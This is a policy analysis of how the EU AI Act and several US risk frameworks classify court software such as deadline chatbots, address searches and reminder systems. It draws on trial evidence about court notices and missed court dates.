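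- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
- It prepares material for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating documents.

The filter is never available for a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances, reliability or behavior. A tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend therefore stays in the high-risk tier, even if it plays only a small part in the judge's decision.

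Lawmakers meant the filter for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but according to the European Commission, providers make no separate assessment of harm beyond the four conditions. If a system meets one of these conditions, the provider may treat the risk as insignificant, even though some risk might remain.

The second condition partly concerns consequences, because the Commission says an improvement shouldn't change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Software that "corrected" the response date in a finished court notice would presumably fail that condition, though it might still qualify under another.

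The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

All of this applies only to systems that match a listed use. Providers of other systems don't have to document or register anything under the filter. Regulators could therefore have a record to check for a court tool that sorts new claims by type, but not for a chatbot that gives thousands of people their deadlines.

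### Which court systems are high-risk

In the justice area, Annex III covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission publishes its examples for courts on its AI Act help site and in the draft guidelines. The table pairs some of them with the harm an error could cause. The Commission doesn't rate that harm, so the last column is an estimate of what could plausibly happen.

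| AI system used by a court | Classification in the draft | What an error could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts decisions in small claims | High-risk | A wrong judgment |
| Drafts payment orders for undisputed debts | High-risk | An order against someone who owes nothing |
| Sorts new claims and recommends whether to admit them | High-risk | The court refuses to hear a valid claim |
| Only sorts new claims by type | Exempt under the filter | Delay |
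| Identifies the parties so that staff can prepare summonses | Not on the list, or exempt | A summons for the wrong person |
| Tells the public about procedural steps, deadlines and remedies | Not on the list | A missed deadline and a default judgment |
| Finds delivery addresses and sends documents | Not on the list | A defendant who never hears about the case |
| Checks whether someone has paid a court fee | Not on the list | The court rejects a filing that someone paid for |
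| Transcribes hearings | Not on the list | Wrong testimony in the case file |

The Act rightly gives a €200 claim the same protection as a €200,000 claim, at least when AI helps with the ruling. The Commission puts AI that drafts small-claims decisions in the high-risk tier and says the filter can't exempt it. A deployer that judged stakes by the sum in dispute would put it in a low tier.

### A wrong deadline

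Suppose a company sues a woman over a small debt she has already paid. She has 20 days to respond, but the court's chatbot tells her 30. She sends proof of payment on day 25. By then the court has granted the company's request for a default judgment. A few weeks later her employer starts to withhold part of her pay.

If the court used AI to draft the judgment, that AI would be high-risk. Its provider would have to make sure it was accurate, and someone at the court would have to oversee it. It would probably work correctly, because the file did show that no response had arrived in time. The error that lost her the case came from the chatbot, which is not on the Act's high-risk list.

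The European Commission doesn't classify court chatbots as high-risk because they inform the public and don't help a judge interpret facts or apply the law. That describes the chatbot's task reasonably well, but excluding chatbots on this basis assumes that the judge's reasoning determines how the case ends, and in a default judgment there may be hardly any reasoning to influence.

The filter has the same limitation. Under the Act's explanatory notes, a system materially influences a decision if it affects the substance and, through that, the outcome. The wrong date changed the outcome of the woman's case without changing anyone's view of the facts or the law, and a wrong date for a traffic ticket could do the same.

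A test based on influence on a judge's reasoning will tend to miss the errors that decide many minor cases, because courts close those cases without a hearing when someone doesn't respond. This is less of a problem in serious cases. A defendant in a murder trial has a lawyer, and a judge will notice if the defendant is missing.

### A misaddressed notice

Suppose instead that the woman never asked a chatbot anything. The court's software searched for her current address, found an old one and sent the claim there. She didn't know about the case, so she didn't respond, and she lost the case and part of her pay as before.

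She is worse off than someone who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot, because that person usually has the court papers and could check the date. She has no papers to check, and the court may send the judgment to the same wrong address.

The European Commission lists address searches and the dispatch of documents among purely ancillary tasks that don't affect the adjudication of individual cases. This is the least convincing of its court examples. The Act gives the right to a fair trial as one reason for its justice category, and it is hard to see how someone gets a fair trial if the claim went to an apartment they left two years ago.

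There is a decent case for the Commission's view. Clerks also send letters to old addresses, and a court can set aside a judgment if the defendant never got the claim. If a mailing tool were high-risk because a lost letter can do harm, a calendar, a scanner with text recognition or a spam filter on the court's email might be too. The high-risk tier would then cover most of the software a court uses.

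The Commission considers the possibility of later harm in its example of software that transcribes hearings. It accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights, but says this doesn't by itself bring the software within the listed use. The software falls outside that use because it only records what people said, though it could be covered if it also picked out the key arguments for the judge.

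So the test covers only the system's task. The chatbot's provider needs to establish only that the system informs the public, and the address software's provider only that the system does clerical work. The default judgment and the lost wages come later in both cases, and neither provider has to consider them when classifying its system.

### Public benefits get a longer look

The European Commission follows consequences further when AI helps to decide who gets public benefits. In one of its examples, software flags applications for possible fraud, and a caseworker reviews each flagged application and makes the decision. The Commission still classifies the software as high-risk because a flag can lead to more scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

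The Commission even considers software errors in the applicant's favor. If an agency wrongly grants a benefit, it may later revoke the benefit or demand the money back, which can damage the person's standard of living. The Commission therefore says that software for granting benefits is high-risk too. This consequence chain is fairly long, since the harm may come months after a decision that the applicant was happy with.

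These examples make the Act's treatment of courts look inconsistent. Software that may delay a benefit payment by flagging an application is high-risk, but software that sends a court claim to the wrong address is not, even though that error can lead to a default judgment, which can be harder to reverse than a delay.

The Commission classes a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits, because the answers influence the caseworker's decision. It does not class a chatbot on a court's website that answers the public's questions about deadlines and remedies as high-risk. But a caseworker has training and colleagues that may help them notice a bad answer, while a member of the public is less likely to notice one and has more to lose from it.

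A list of uses can therefore account for later consequences if lawmakers describe the uses broadly enough. For benefits, they listed both evaluating eligibility and deciding it, and the Commission interprets both broadly. For courts, they listed help with the judge's reasoning. They could also add AI that tells people about deadlines with legal effects and still keep the list closed. But the benefits category doesn't cover that either, because it concerns AI that an agency uses to evaluate applicants rather than AI that applicants use to understand the agency.

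### Cameras and traffic fines

Many traffic violations in Europe are administrative offenses rather than crimes, and the European Commission excludes administrative offenses from the law enforcement area of Annex III. But a country's label doesn't decide whether an offense is criminal, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law. Courts look at how national law classifies the offense, what kind of offense it is, including whether the rule is meant to punish or deter, and how severe the penalty can be. A speeding fine is meant to do both, so a court could decide that some traffic offenses count as criminal under Annex III.

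For cameras, the answer would make little difference. The law enforcement area covers AI that assesses the risk that someone will offend or become a victim of crime, works like a lie detector, evaluates the reliability of evidence, or profiles people during criminal investigations. A speed camera does none of these things. The Commission says that systems that detect drivers speeding, running red lights or using a phone generally fall outside the high-risk tier, as do license plate readers and chatbots that give general information on police websites.

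Under the draft, a European transit agency would have no high-risk duties to meet before switching on bus cameras like the ones that ticketed legally parked cars in New York.

If a court did treat a traffic offense as criminal, AI that police used to check whether a camera's photograph was authentic might be high-risk, because it would evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal case. The camera that took the photograph and generated the ticket still wouldn't be high-risk, so a city would have to follow more rules for the check than for the camera.

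The Commission warns that the way people use, store and interpret data from license plate readers can later create privacy risks. As with transcripts, it leaves the classification unchanged despite these risks.

### Chatbots for the person with the ticket

The justice category doesn't cover a company that sells legal help to drivers, however much its customers rely on it. The European Commission explains that people in a dispute and their lawyers don't act on behalf of a judicial authority, so AI meant for them isn't covered. A European version of DoNotPay could write parking ticket appeals, calculate deadlines and recommend pleas without becoming high-risk under this category.

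If the provider of a general chatbot like ChatGPT presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. The system then counts as high-risk, especially where such uses are feasible and easy to foresee. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising encourages them.

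A general chatbot could therefore end up in the high-risk tier because a judge might use it to draft a ruling. A driver who asked it about a ticket might benefit from the extra testing, but only by accident. An app made solely for drivers with tickets would stay out of the tier, even if every one of its answers concerned a legal deadline. The chatbot's provider could also avoid the tier by clearly excluding work for judges and all the other listed uses in everything it publishes. Drivers would then lose the protection, although the chatbot's answers to them would be just as risky.

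A court may also take on the provider's duties if it uses a general chatbot that isn't classified as high-risk to draft small-claims decisions, because this changes the system's intended purpose. Putting the same chatbot on its website to answer questions about deadlines doesn't give the court those duties.

AI that helps arbitrators, ombudsmen or complaints boards settle disputes outside court can also be high-risk, provided the outcome has legal effects for the people involved. If an independent board used AI to apply the law to appeals against parking charges, that system could fall within the high-risk list, but the chatbot a driver used to write the appeal would not.

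### When linked systems count as one

A provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If several AI systems work together and their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as a single system. A part that would be exempt on its own then loses its exemption. The rule also applies to AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions.

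This part of the test comes closest to capturing a consequence chain. Suppose a court buys software that finds the defendant's address, sends the claim, calculates the deadline, checks for a response and drafts the default judgment. The whole package, including the address search, would probably be high-risk because the parts work together to produce a ruling. The provider would then have to consider what happens when the address is wrong.

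If the court bought the address search separately and used it only to mail letters, the search would probably be exempt or not on the high-risk list. The Commission allows this for parts that are separable and don't feed into the decision. A wrong address would endanger the defendant just as much, but the rules that apply would depend on how the court had bought and connected its software.

The rule also can't cover consequences that involve several organizations. In the California example, a court's record of a missed deadline can lead to a license suspension by the motor vehicle department, a police stop and a lost job. Each organization makes its own decision with its own systems, and nobody designed those systems to serve a common purpose.

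Some later steps may themselves be high-risk. Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, selects job applicants or helps officials examine visa applications. A small legal matter can do lasting damage in these areas, among others, so the Act may seem to cover the harm eventually.

But each of those systems might work correctly and still pass the damage on. A credit-scoring system that lowers the woman's score because of a default judgment has read the record accurately. Its provider can test it thoroughly without learning that a chatbot's mistake led to the judgment.

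### The case for a fixed list

A test based on actual consequences would be hard to apply because the provider has to classify its system before anyone uses it. The provider doesn't yet know who will ask about a ticket, what other debts they have or whether they drive for a living. Two providers that made different assumptions about their users could put identical chatbots in different tiers.

The consequences would also vary by country. The Commission wants each classification to apply throughout the EU so that companies can sell the same system in every member state. If missing a deadline led to a small surcharge in one country and a criminal charge in another, a test based on harm could give the same chatbot a different classification in each. A sudden change in enforcement could then move it to another tier, as the 2025 action against foreign students in the United States would have done.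 Under a fixed list, a provider at least knows its obligations.

The other main argument is proportionality. Most people who get a slightly wrong answer about a small fine lose little or nothing, and the high-risk duties cost money that a small court may not have. Alaska's courts, which faced no such law, took more than a year to build a chatbot for one subject. If a European court had to meet the full high-risk requirements for a chatbot about deadlines, it might not offer one, and some people would miss their deadlines because they had no answer at all.

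These are good reasons not to classify every court chatbot as high-risk, but weaker reasons to require no assessment of consequences at all. Although a provider can't predict exactly who will use its chatbot, a court knows what happens to people who miss its deadlines.

The Commission also says that providers must interpret the filter's conditions narrowly, since exemptions weaken rules that protect fundamental rights. This makes it harder for a system on the list to avoid being classified as high-risk, but it doesn't affect the court chatbot or the address search, which don't need an exemption because they aren't on the list.

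### Other laws that still apply

Other laws still apply to a system outside the high-risk tier. The European Commission points out that the Act leaves EU rules on consumer protection, product safety and data protection in force. A person's home address is personal data, so data protection law could apply to the misaddressed notice. Consumer law could apply to a company that misled customers about its legal chatbot, much as US consumer law applied to DoNotPay.

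It is harder to say which law covers the wrong deadline. The time limit for answering a claim is a general rule, not information about a particular person, so data protection law may not help. A court that offers a free chatbot isn't selling anything, so consumer law may not apply. National law might make the court responsible for the mistake or let the woman reopen her case, but that would help her only after the judgment.

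The AI Act requires providers to make clear to people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lawmakers didn't postpone this duty when they delayed the high-risk rules. The notice might persuade some people to check the date, but it doesn't make the date more likely to be right.

### Adding a use to the list

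The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, and the Act requires a yearly review of the list. Under Article 7 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a new use must belong to one of Annex III's eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

Article 7 comes much closer to covering consequence chains than the test that providers apply. Among other things, the Commission must consider how severe the harm could be, whether it falls disproportionately on a particular group, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. It must also consider whether the people affected can realistically avoid relying on the result, and whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the deployer.

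These criteria would make a fairly strong case for classifying software that finds addresses for court claims as high-risk. Defendants can't choose whether the court uses it, they have far less power than the court, and they may not discover a mistake until it is difficult to undo. The case is weaker for court chatbots, because people can ignore them and check the official papers, though someone who reads the language poorly may not be able to understand those papers.

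The Commission also has to consider the system's benefits and harm that has already occurred. Evidence of that harm would be hard to get, because the high-risk rules do not require providers of unlisted systems to find out how often a wrong answer makes someone miss a deadline. This lack of evidence could then keep a use off the list.

Even if the Commission applied these criteria well, it would decide only whether a whole category of systems belonged on the list. It wouldn't distinguish a chatbot used mostly by people with one parking ticket from one used mostly by people with old debts and suspended licenses.

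### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk duties for Annex III do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the delay was partly because the technical standards providers would use to show compliance weren't ready. The first standard, on quality management, came out that October, and the rest were still in development.

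The European Commission published its draft guidelines on May 19, 2026, and took comments until July 23. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the court examples could still change. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

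From December 2027, certain deployers of listed high-risk systems will also have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it, and update the assessment if relevant facts change. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft form for this assessment until January 15, 2027. A court that bought AI to draft small-claims judgments might have to fill in the form and consider how a wrong judgment would affect litigants, but it wouldn't have to do this for a chatbot that tells litigants when to respond.

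## Do other risk schemes do better?

American courts don't have to follow the EU's list, and several US groups have written their own schemes. Some of these are better as written because their criteria include whether an error could lead to detention and how easily someone could correct it. A provider classifying a system under the EU Act can ignore both. But none of the US schemes includes the facts that make a ticket serious for a particular driver, such as an old unpaid fine or a commercial license. They also differ on where a simple court chatbot belongs.

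### RAND's ratings for court software

The most detailed US scheme comes from the research organization RAND. In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) sorted 95 uses of AI in policing, courts, prisons and probation, and rated the "equity risk" of each, usually as low, medium or high. They advise officials who buy such software, including court administrators, to set strict rules for high-stakes decisions and streamlined ones for routine administration. A court that followed this advice would give low-rated software fewer safeguards.

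Most of the software that handles minor legal matters gets a low rating. The table gives the ratings and the main reasons listed for them.

| Use of AI | Equity risk | Main reasons listed |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Low | Administrative; errors are easy to see |
| Court-date reminders | Low | Influences whether people comply and take part |
| Tracking court appearances | Low | Affects liberty-related conditions; others reuse the output |
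| Tracking payments and fees | Low | Affects liberty-related conditions; others reuse the output |
| Monitoring court-ordered conditions | Medium | Affects liberty-related conditions; others reuse the output |
| Checking for warrants | Medium | Errors may spread through an arrest before anyone verifies them |
| Translation | Medium | Errors may spread before anyone verifies them |
| Chatbots for public information | Low | Informational |
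| Legal assistance tools | Medium | Affects access to legal help |

Warren and colleagues warn that even low-rated uses can do harm: scheduling errors can raise due process concerns, and inaccurate compliance records can have "significant consequences for individuals". They also imagine scheduling software that gives poor defendants court times in the middle of the day and saves the early and late ones for richer people, so that the poor defendants would lose a full day's work. Scheduling still keeps its low rating, and an administrator who looked only at the ratings wouldn't know about these concerns.

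### What the equity score measures

Warren and colleagues define equity risk as the likelihood that a system will affect some groups worse than others, particularly by race, ethnicity or income. They judge it from the system's design, data and use, not from results. A system can therefore get a low rating even if its errors could do serious harm. If a faulty reminder system sent the wrong court date to 5% of defendants at random, its errors would affect every group equally, but some of those defendants could still end up in jail.

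The score covers more than inequality. It rests mainly on five factors: how serious the consequences of acting on the output are, where in the process the system operates, how much later steps rely on it, how easily people can spot errors, and whether those affected can contest them. High ratings usually involve four or five of these factors, while low ratings usually rest on one or two, mostly low stakes and visible errors. The raters combine the factors by judgment, without a formula.

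A low rating thus depends partly on the assumption that the stakes are low, so a court that cited the rating as proof that its reminders were low-stakes would be arguing in a circle.

The score also tends to give a lower rating to applications used early in the process, because someone may catch the error later. But an early error in a consequence chain has the most steps left to affect. Warren and colleagues recognize this problem and say that early errors are riskier when they carry over into later decisions. For example, if a reminder gives the wrong date, the judge sees only that the defendant is absent, so the error looks like an ordinary failure to appear.

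Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile. Tracking payments and monitoring court-ordered conditions have different ratings but the same listed reasons. Electronic monitoring is rated medium in the main list and high in the list of reasons. The ratings also assume human oversight unless the entry specifies otherwise, but the taxonomy labels reminders, payment tracking and public chatbots "fully automated", which it defines as having no human involvement. The ratings are still a useful guide to where problems are likely, but the difference between low and medium is a matter of opinion.

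### Better notices in New York

Researchers have measured how much court notices matter, so we can partly check the low rating for reminders. The largest studies took place in New York City, where police issue a criminal summons for offenses such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. People who get one usually aren't arrested but must appear in court 60 to 90 days later. In 2015 about 40% of them, roughly 100,000 people, missed the date. When someone misses it, the court opens a warrant, and the person may face a further $250 fine and up to 15 days in jail.

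The old summons form put the court date near the bottom, below details such as the defendant's height and hair color, and mentioned warrants only on the back. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah worked with the city to move the date to the top and put the warning about warrants in bold on the front, as they describe in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020).

Police officers switched to the new form in 2016 as they used up their old pads or got new ones from a supervisor. The researchers compared people who got one of an officer's last old forms with people who got one of the same officer's first new ones. The two groups had similar offenses and similar records of missing court. The new form cut missed court dates from 47% to about 41%.

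The researchers also tested text reminders on about 23,000 people who had given the officer a phone number. They randomly assigned people to get either three messages in the week before court or none. Of those who got no messages, 37.9% missed their court date, compared with 29.9% of those who got them. The most effective set of messages both warned about arrest and encouraged people to plan their trip. It cut missed dates by 26%, the figure the California Senate committee cited.

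The researchers estimate that the form and the texts together prevented at least 30,000 warrants in about three years. New York courts dismiss about two thirds of these cases when the person shows up, so some 20,000 people had their cases dismissed instead of having an open warrant. The data don't show how many of the warrants would have led to an arrest.

Reminders may also help poorer people more. In an exploratory analysis, Fishbane and colleagues found that the texts cut missed dates by 12.5 percentage points among people from the poorest fifth of neighborhoods, compared with 6.4 points among everyone else. The new form's effect did not clearly differ between the two groups. If the result for texts is right, a breakdown in the reminder system would do the most harm in poor neighborhoods, so reminders would deserve more than a low risk rating even on a scale that measured only inequality.

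### From a missed reminder to jail

A later trial tracked whether people were jailed for missing court dates. In *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) studied 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. They randomly assigned about half to get text reminders seven days, three days and one day before each court date.

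At their first court date, 12.1% of clients without reminders got a bench warrant, compared with 9.7% of those with reminders. The share jailed over a missed date, with no new charges, was 6.6% without reminders and 5.2% with them. The true reduction in jailing could be as small as 0.2 percentage points or as large as 2.6.

These clients faced felony or misdemeanor charges or had allegedly broken the terms of their supervision. About half of the office's clients who got a bench warrant between 2019 and 2021 went to jail within two years. That is far above the estimated 8% a year for Texans with warrants for unpaid fines, so the results probably overstate the risk of jail for someone with a speeding ticket.

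Other trials have had weaker results. Of the five earlier trials that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list, including New York's, only two found a clear reduction in missed dates. A trial with 10,228 defendants found a drop of 2 points, which could have been due to chance. Another, with 946 defendants, found 1.8 points *more* warrants among people who got reminders. If that trial had two equal groups, chance alone could shift the result by about 5 points in either direction, so it is weak evidence either way.

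J-PAL, a research center that runs randomized trials of social policies, describes a trial in rural Shasta County, California, in *The Effect of Text Message Reminders on Failure to Appear in Court*. The trial included people without stable housing. Among participants who had stable housing, reminders cut missed court dates by about 6 percentage points from a rate of 50%, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

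The trial most relevant to tickets had the largest relative effect. It covered 30,870 defendants. Among those who got no reminder, 21% missed their first hearing. Text reminders cut that rate by 8.2 percentage points, or 39%, but made no clear difference to jail bookings. This appears to be the trial that J-PAL describes elsewhere, in which over two thirds of the cases were in traffic court. If so, text reminders can prevent many missed traffic court dates.

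The results may be mixed partly because people miss court for different reasons. A reminder helps someone who forgot the date but does nothing for someone who has no car or can't find childcare. It also has to reach the right person. In Santa Clara, 57 of the 2,898 clients assigned to get texts opted out because the office had the wrong number.

### Would a faulty notice do the opposite?

If a good notice prevents warrants, a bad one may cause them, but how well this reasoning works depends on what is wrong with the notice.

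It works best for a notice that is accurate but unclear. New York's old form gave the right date and mentioned the warrant, but people still missed court more often than they did with the new one. In a laboratory test, 19% of people who had just seen the old form could recall the date, compared with 38% for the new form. Software that summarized a summons and left the court date until the last line could plausibly do similar harm.

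The evidence is also fairly direct for reminders that never arrive, because the control groups received none. Suppose a software fault stopped all reminders to 1,000 clients like those in Santa Clara. At the trial's rates, about 25 more would get a warrant at their first court date, and about 14 more would eventually go to jail, though the jail figure could be as low as two or as high as 26. The harm might be greater if the clients had come to depend on the texts, since the people in the trial had never received them from that office before.

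No trial has tested a reminder with the wrong date, for ethical reasons. The New York results give a rough range for the effect of a date that is too late. About 70 of every 100 people who got correct reminders came to court. If all 100 trusted the wrong date, those 70 would miss their hearing too. If all 100 ignored it and behaved as though they had received no text, about eight more would miss court than with a correct reminder. The real number would probably fall in between, because some people would check the summons.

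It also matters whether the error makes someone early or late. Someone who arrives a few days early can usually find out the right date, while someone a few days late may already have a warrant. New York even allowed some flexibility in the week before a hearing. A test that scored both errors the same would miss this difference.

A mistranslated date would also affect groups unequally. In Santa Clara, 22% of the clients had asked for Spanish or Vietnamese. If the translation software got dates wrong in those languages, the English-speaking staff might never notice the error.

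The inference is weaker for chatbots than for reminders. Courts send reminders to people who may have forgotten their date, while people who ask a chatbot already remember that they have to do something. These trials also measured attendance, whereas many drivers only need to pay by a deadline. Still, the experiments show that court notices affect warrants and, in one trial, jail, so calling a system "informational" is a poor reason to assume its stakes are low.

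### A two-tier test for justice agencies

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) comes closer to addressing consequence chains. The Council, the US policy group for which RAND produced its taxonomy, published this framework two months before the taxonomy. An agency first screens out unacceptable uses, such as software that decides on detention without substantial human review. It then rates everything else as low or substantial risk.

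To count as low-risk, a system should have no direct effect on anyone's liberty or legal rights, and its errors should do minimal harm and be easy to correct. The agency answers eight questions, and a single "yes" probably makes the risk substantial. The questions include whether errors could result in wrongful detention or violations of rights, and whether the system directly affects due process, could have an unjustified effect on one group, or makes it harder to contest a decision.

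Reminder software would probably count as substantial risk under this test, even though RAND gives it a low equity rating, because texting a defendant the wrong date could lead to an arrest. But the result depends on which consequences the assessor considers. An assessor who looks only at the text message could say that it detains nobody, and even one who considers the warrant that follows might hesitate to call the risk substantial, because the arrest would technically be lawful.

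The software might still end up in the higher tier, because another question is whether the system processes sensitive personal data, and a list of defendants' phone numbers and court dates could qualify. The court would then take more care with the reminders, but its staff might concentrate on privacy and never ask what a wrong date could do.

The Council on Criminal Justice deliberately set a low threshold, suggesting that "substantial" could begin at 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. This should catch more consequence chains, but the extra requirements are considerable. They include independent testing, a human rights impact assessment, a community advisory committee and a full reassessment every year. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues put the cost of their text reminders at about 60 cents per defendant per case. A small court might decide that such a cheap service wasn't worth the paperwork, and its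 defendants would then get no reminders.

The framework also includes something close to the no-tool baseline, which RAND's ratings leave out. Agencies must compare the AI system with their current practice and consider whether it makes the process more or less risky. They score its likely benefits separately. Reminder software with good trial results would rank as both a substantial opportunity and a substantial risk, and the advice for that combination is to go ahead carefully.

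Even so, the framework wouldn't reliably identify the drivers with the most to lose. Agencies using it are supposed to check how well a system performs for groups defined by characteristics such as race, gender, age or income. The average for a group might not distinguish a truck driver with one earlier conviction, or a foreign student, from drivers with less to lose.

The framework also doesn't account for how long a harm might take to appear. A court must run a pilot before full deployment, but it can choose the pilot's length if the system is low-risk. A pilot of a few months would have missed the extra jail bookings in Oklahoma County, which appeared only after 21 months.

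### The federal "high-impact" label

US federal agencies have a separate category called high-impact AI. As Warren and colleagues summarize the guidance, a system is high-impact if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects things like people's civil rights, their access to services or public safety, whether the effect is legal, material or binding. Agencies must formally assess the impact of these systems and manage their risks.

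This definition could cover a deadline chatbot if an agency read it broadly. Suppose a federal agency's chatbot tells someone when to appeal the loss of a benefit. The person relies on that date, so the chatbot's output is the principal basis for an action with legal effects. But the agency could reply that the definition concerns its own decisions, and that it didn't base its decision to end the benefit on the chatbot's output. On that reading, the chatbot would fall outside the category, just as a court chatbot falls outside the EU's high-risk list.

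The definition depends on how significant an effect is, but not on how long it lasts or whether anyone can reverse it. It also applies only to federal agencies, so a county traffic court could ignore it.

### A research score with harm weights

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested how fairly eight language models treat different groups of people in nine areas of use, and weighted each area by how much harm bias could do there. Legal judgment, medicine, hiring and mental health got a weight of 3; education, translation and recommendations got 2; and news summaries and general chatbots got 1.

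Each of the 12 tests produces a fairness score between 0 and 1, and a model's overall result is the weighted average of its scores. Claude 4, for example, scored 0.28 on the legal test and 0.76 on one of the chatbot tests. The plain average of those two scores is 0.52, but the weighted average is 0.40, because the legal test counts three times as much.

Mekky and colleagues report that the weights substantially changed the ranking of the models, but their figures don't support this. The column they label "unweighted" matches each model's score on a single chatbot test, which looks like a mistake. A plain average of all 12 published scores gives nearly the same ranking as the weighted average. The weights swap the second and third models and the bottom two, and the other four keep their places.

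A ratio of 3 to 1 is also small compared with the differences in what people can lose. In the invented example at the start, one wrong date cost most users $50 and two users $20,000 each, a ratio of 400 to 1. Both losses came from the same chatbot, so a single weight for the whole area, however large, couldn't distinguish between them.

The researchers sensibly based their tiers on whether people could reverse the harm, whether the system mainly served vulnerable groups, and whether the harm was immediate or built up over time. They acknowledge that the tiers involve "subjective judgment" and that hospitals, schools or regulators might reasonably choose other weights.

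Their reason for putting general chatbots in the mildest tier is less convincing. They argue that users generally understand a chatbot's limits, don't treat its answers as authoritative and can easily look elsewhere. But most people in the British survey described earlier trusted chatbot information at least somewhat, and someone who gets a court notice on a Friday evening may have nobody else to ask until Monday.

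Mekky and colleagues add that a specialized chatbot for legal advice would belong in a different tier. ChatGPT would therefore be a mild-harm system and a legal app built on the same model might be a severe-harm one, even though a driver who got the same wrong deadline from either would face the same late fee.

An AI company can just as easily change its own rules for handling a question, as Anthropic did when it dropped its restriction on legal advice, but this doesn't change the consequences of missing a deadline.

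### Where one deadline chatbot would land

Suppose a county court puts a chatbot on its website that tells drivers when they must respond to a ticket. The chatbot's risk tier depends largely on how the assessor labels it. In RAND's taxonomy, it would have a low equity rating if labeled a source of public information and a medium one if labeled legal assistance.

A driver can cross that line from information to advice within one conversation, by asking "When is my ticket due?" and then "Should I just pay it?" A bad answer to the second question could put a truck driver with an earlier conviction out of work for two months. If the court classified the chatbot by the first question, it might never test how the chatbot answers the second.

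The table shows where this chatbot falls in each scheme, assuming a European court for the EU Act. The last column covers how long harm lasts, whether people can reverse it and which groups it affects.

| Scheme | Where the chatbot lands | What decides the tier | Duration, reversibility and groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the draft guidelines | Not high-risk | It informs the public and doesn't help a judge | Providers don't consider them when they check the list; the Commission considers reversibility and vulnerable groups when it adds a use |
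| RAND taxonomy, in Warren and colleagues | Low as public information, medium as legal assistance | Judgment based mainly on five factors | Considers whether people can contest errors and whether groups fare differently, but not duration |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | Probably substantial risk | One "yes" to any of eight questions | Considers ease of correction and unequal effects, but not duration |
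| US federal high-impact category | Outside its scope; unclear for a similar federal chatbot | Whether the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | The definition covers effects on civil rights, but not duration or reversibility |
| HALF, in Mekky and colleagues | Weight of 1 as a general chatbot, possibly 3 as a legal one | The area of use | Considers irreversibility, vulnerable groups and whether harm is immediate or builds up |

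## Why do deployers underestimate the stakes?

The best-supported explanation is that many deployers never estimate the stakes at all. Others consider the risk but expect a person to catch the mistakes, or have an incentive to choose a lower risk tier because it brings fewer duties.

Researchers do not appear to have asked courts or legal-help companies why they gave a ticket chatbot a low risk rating. The evidence comes from audits of government agencies, interviews with organizations in other fields, and documents that AI developers wrote. It supports some explanations much better than others.

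| Possible reason for a low rating | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A human will catch the error | Direct: people gave this reason in interviews |
| A lower tier brings fewer duties | Direct evidence of the incentive, little on how often anyone acts on it |
| Only the first harm counts | Direct for the written schemes, inferred for deployers |
| A disclaimer covers the risk | Direct evidence that developers write them, inferred that they lower ratings |
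| The average user stands for everyone | Inferred from how the schemes work |
| Only some users complain | Inferred from cases |
| Someone else pays the later cost | Conjecture |
| The sum on the ticket is small | Conjecture |

### No estimate at all

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations about their AI. They reported 433 systems, including some they no longer used. According to the Court's report, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the organizations classified most of their systems as "minimal risk", even though they hadn't weighed the risks of more than half of the 433 against the benefits.

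One organization told the Netherlands Court of Audit that it had labeled relatively simple AI, and AI with no external impact, as minimal risk. According to the court's slides, the organization had yet to do "the actual classification" and expected to change some labels when it did.

Most of these systems may well deserve a low rating, since about two thirds mainly served internal processes and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. But the organizations didn't know whether 35% of the systems in use were meeting expectations, in some cases because they had never set any goals. An organization that doesn't know how well a system is working is unlikely to notice that its rating was wrong.

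The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied AI in areas where the stakes are plainly higher: asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Its report, *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), draws on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts. None of the providers or deployers assessed the effects on people's fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Nobody working on law enforcement systems mentioned the right to a defense.

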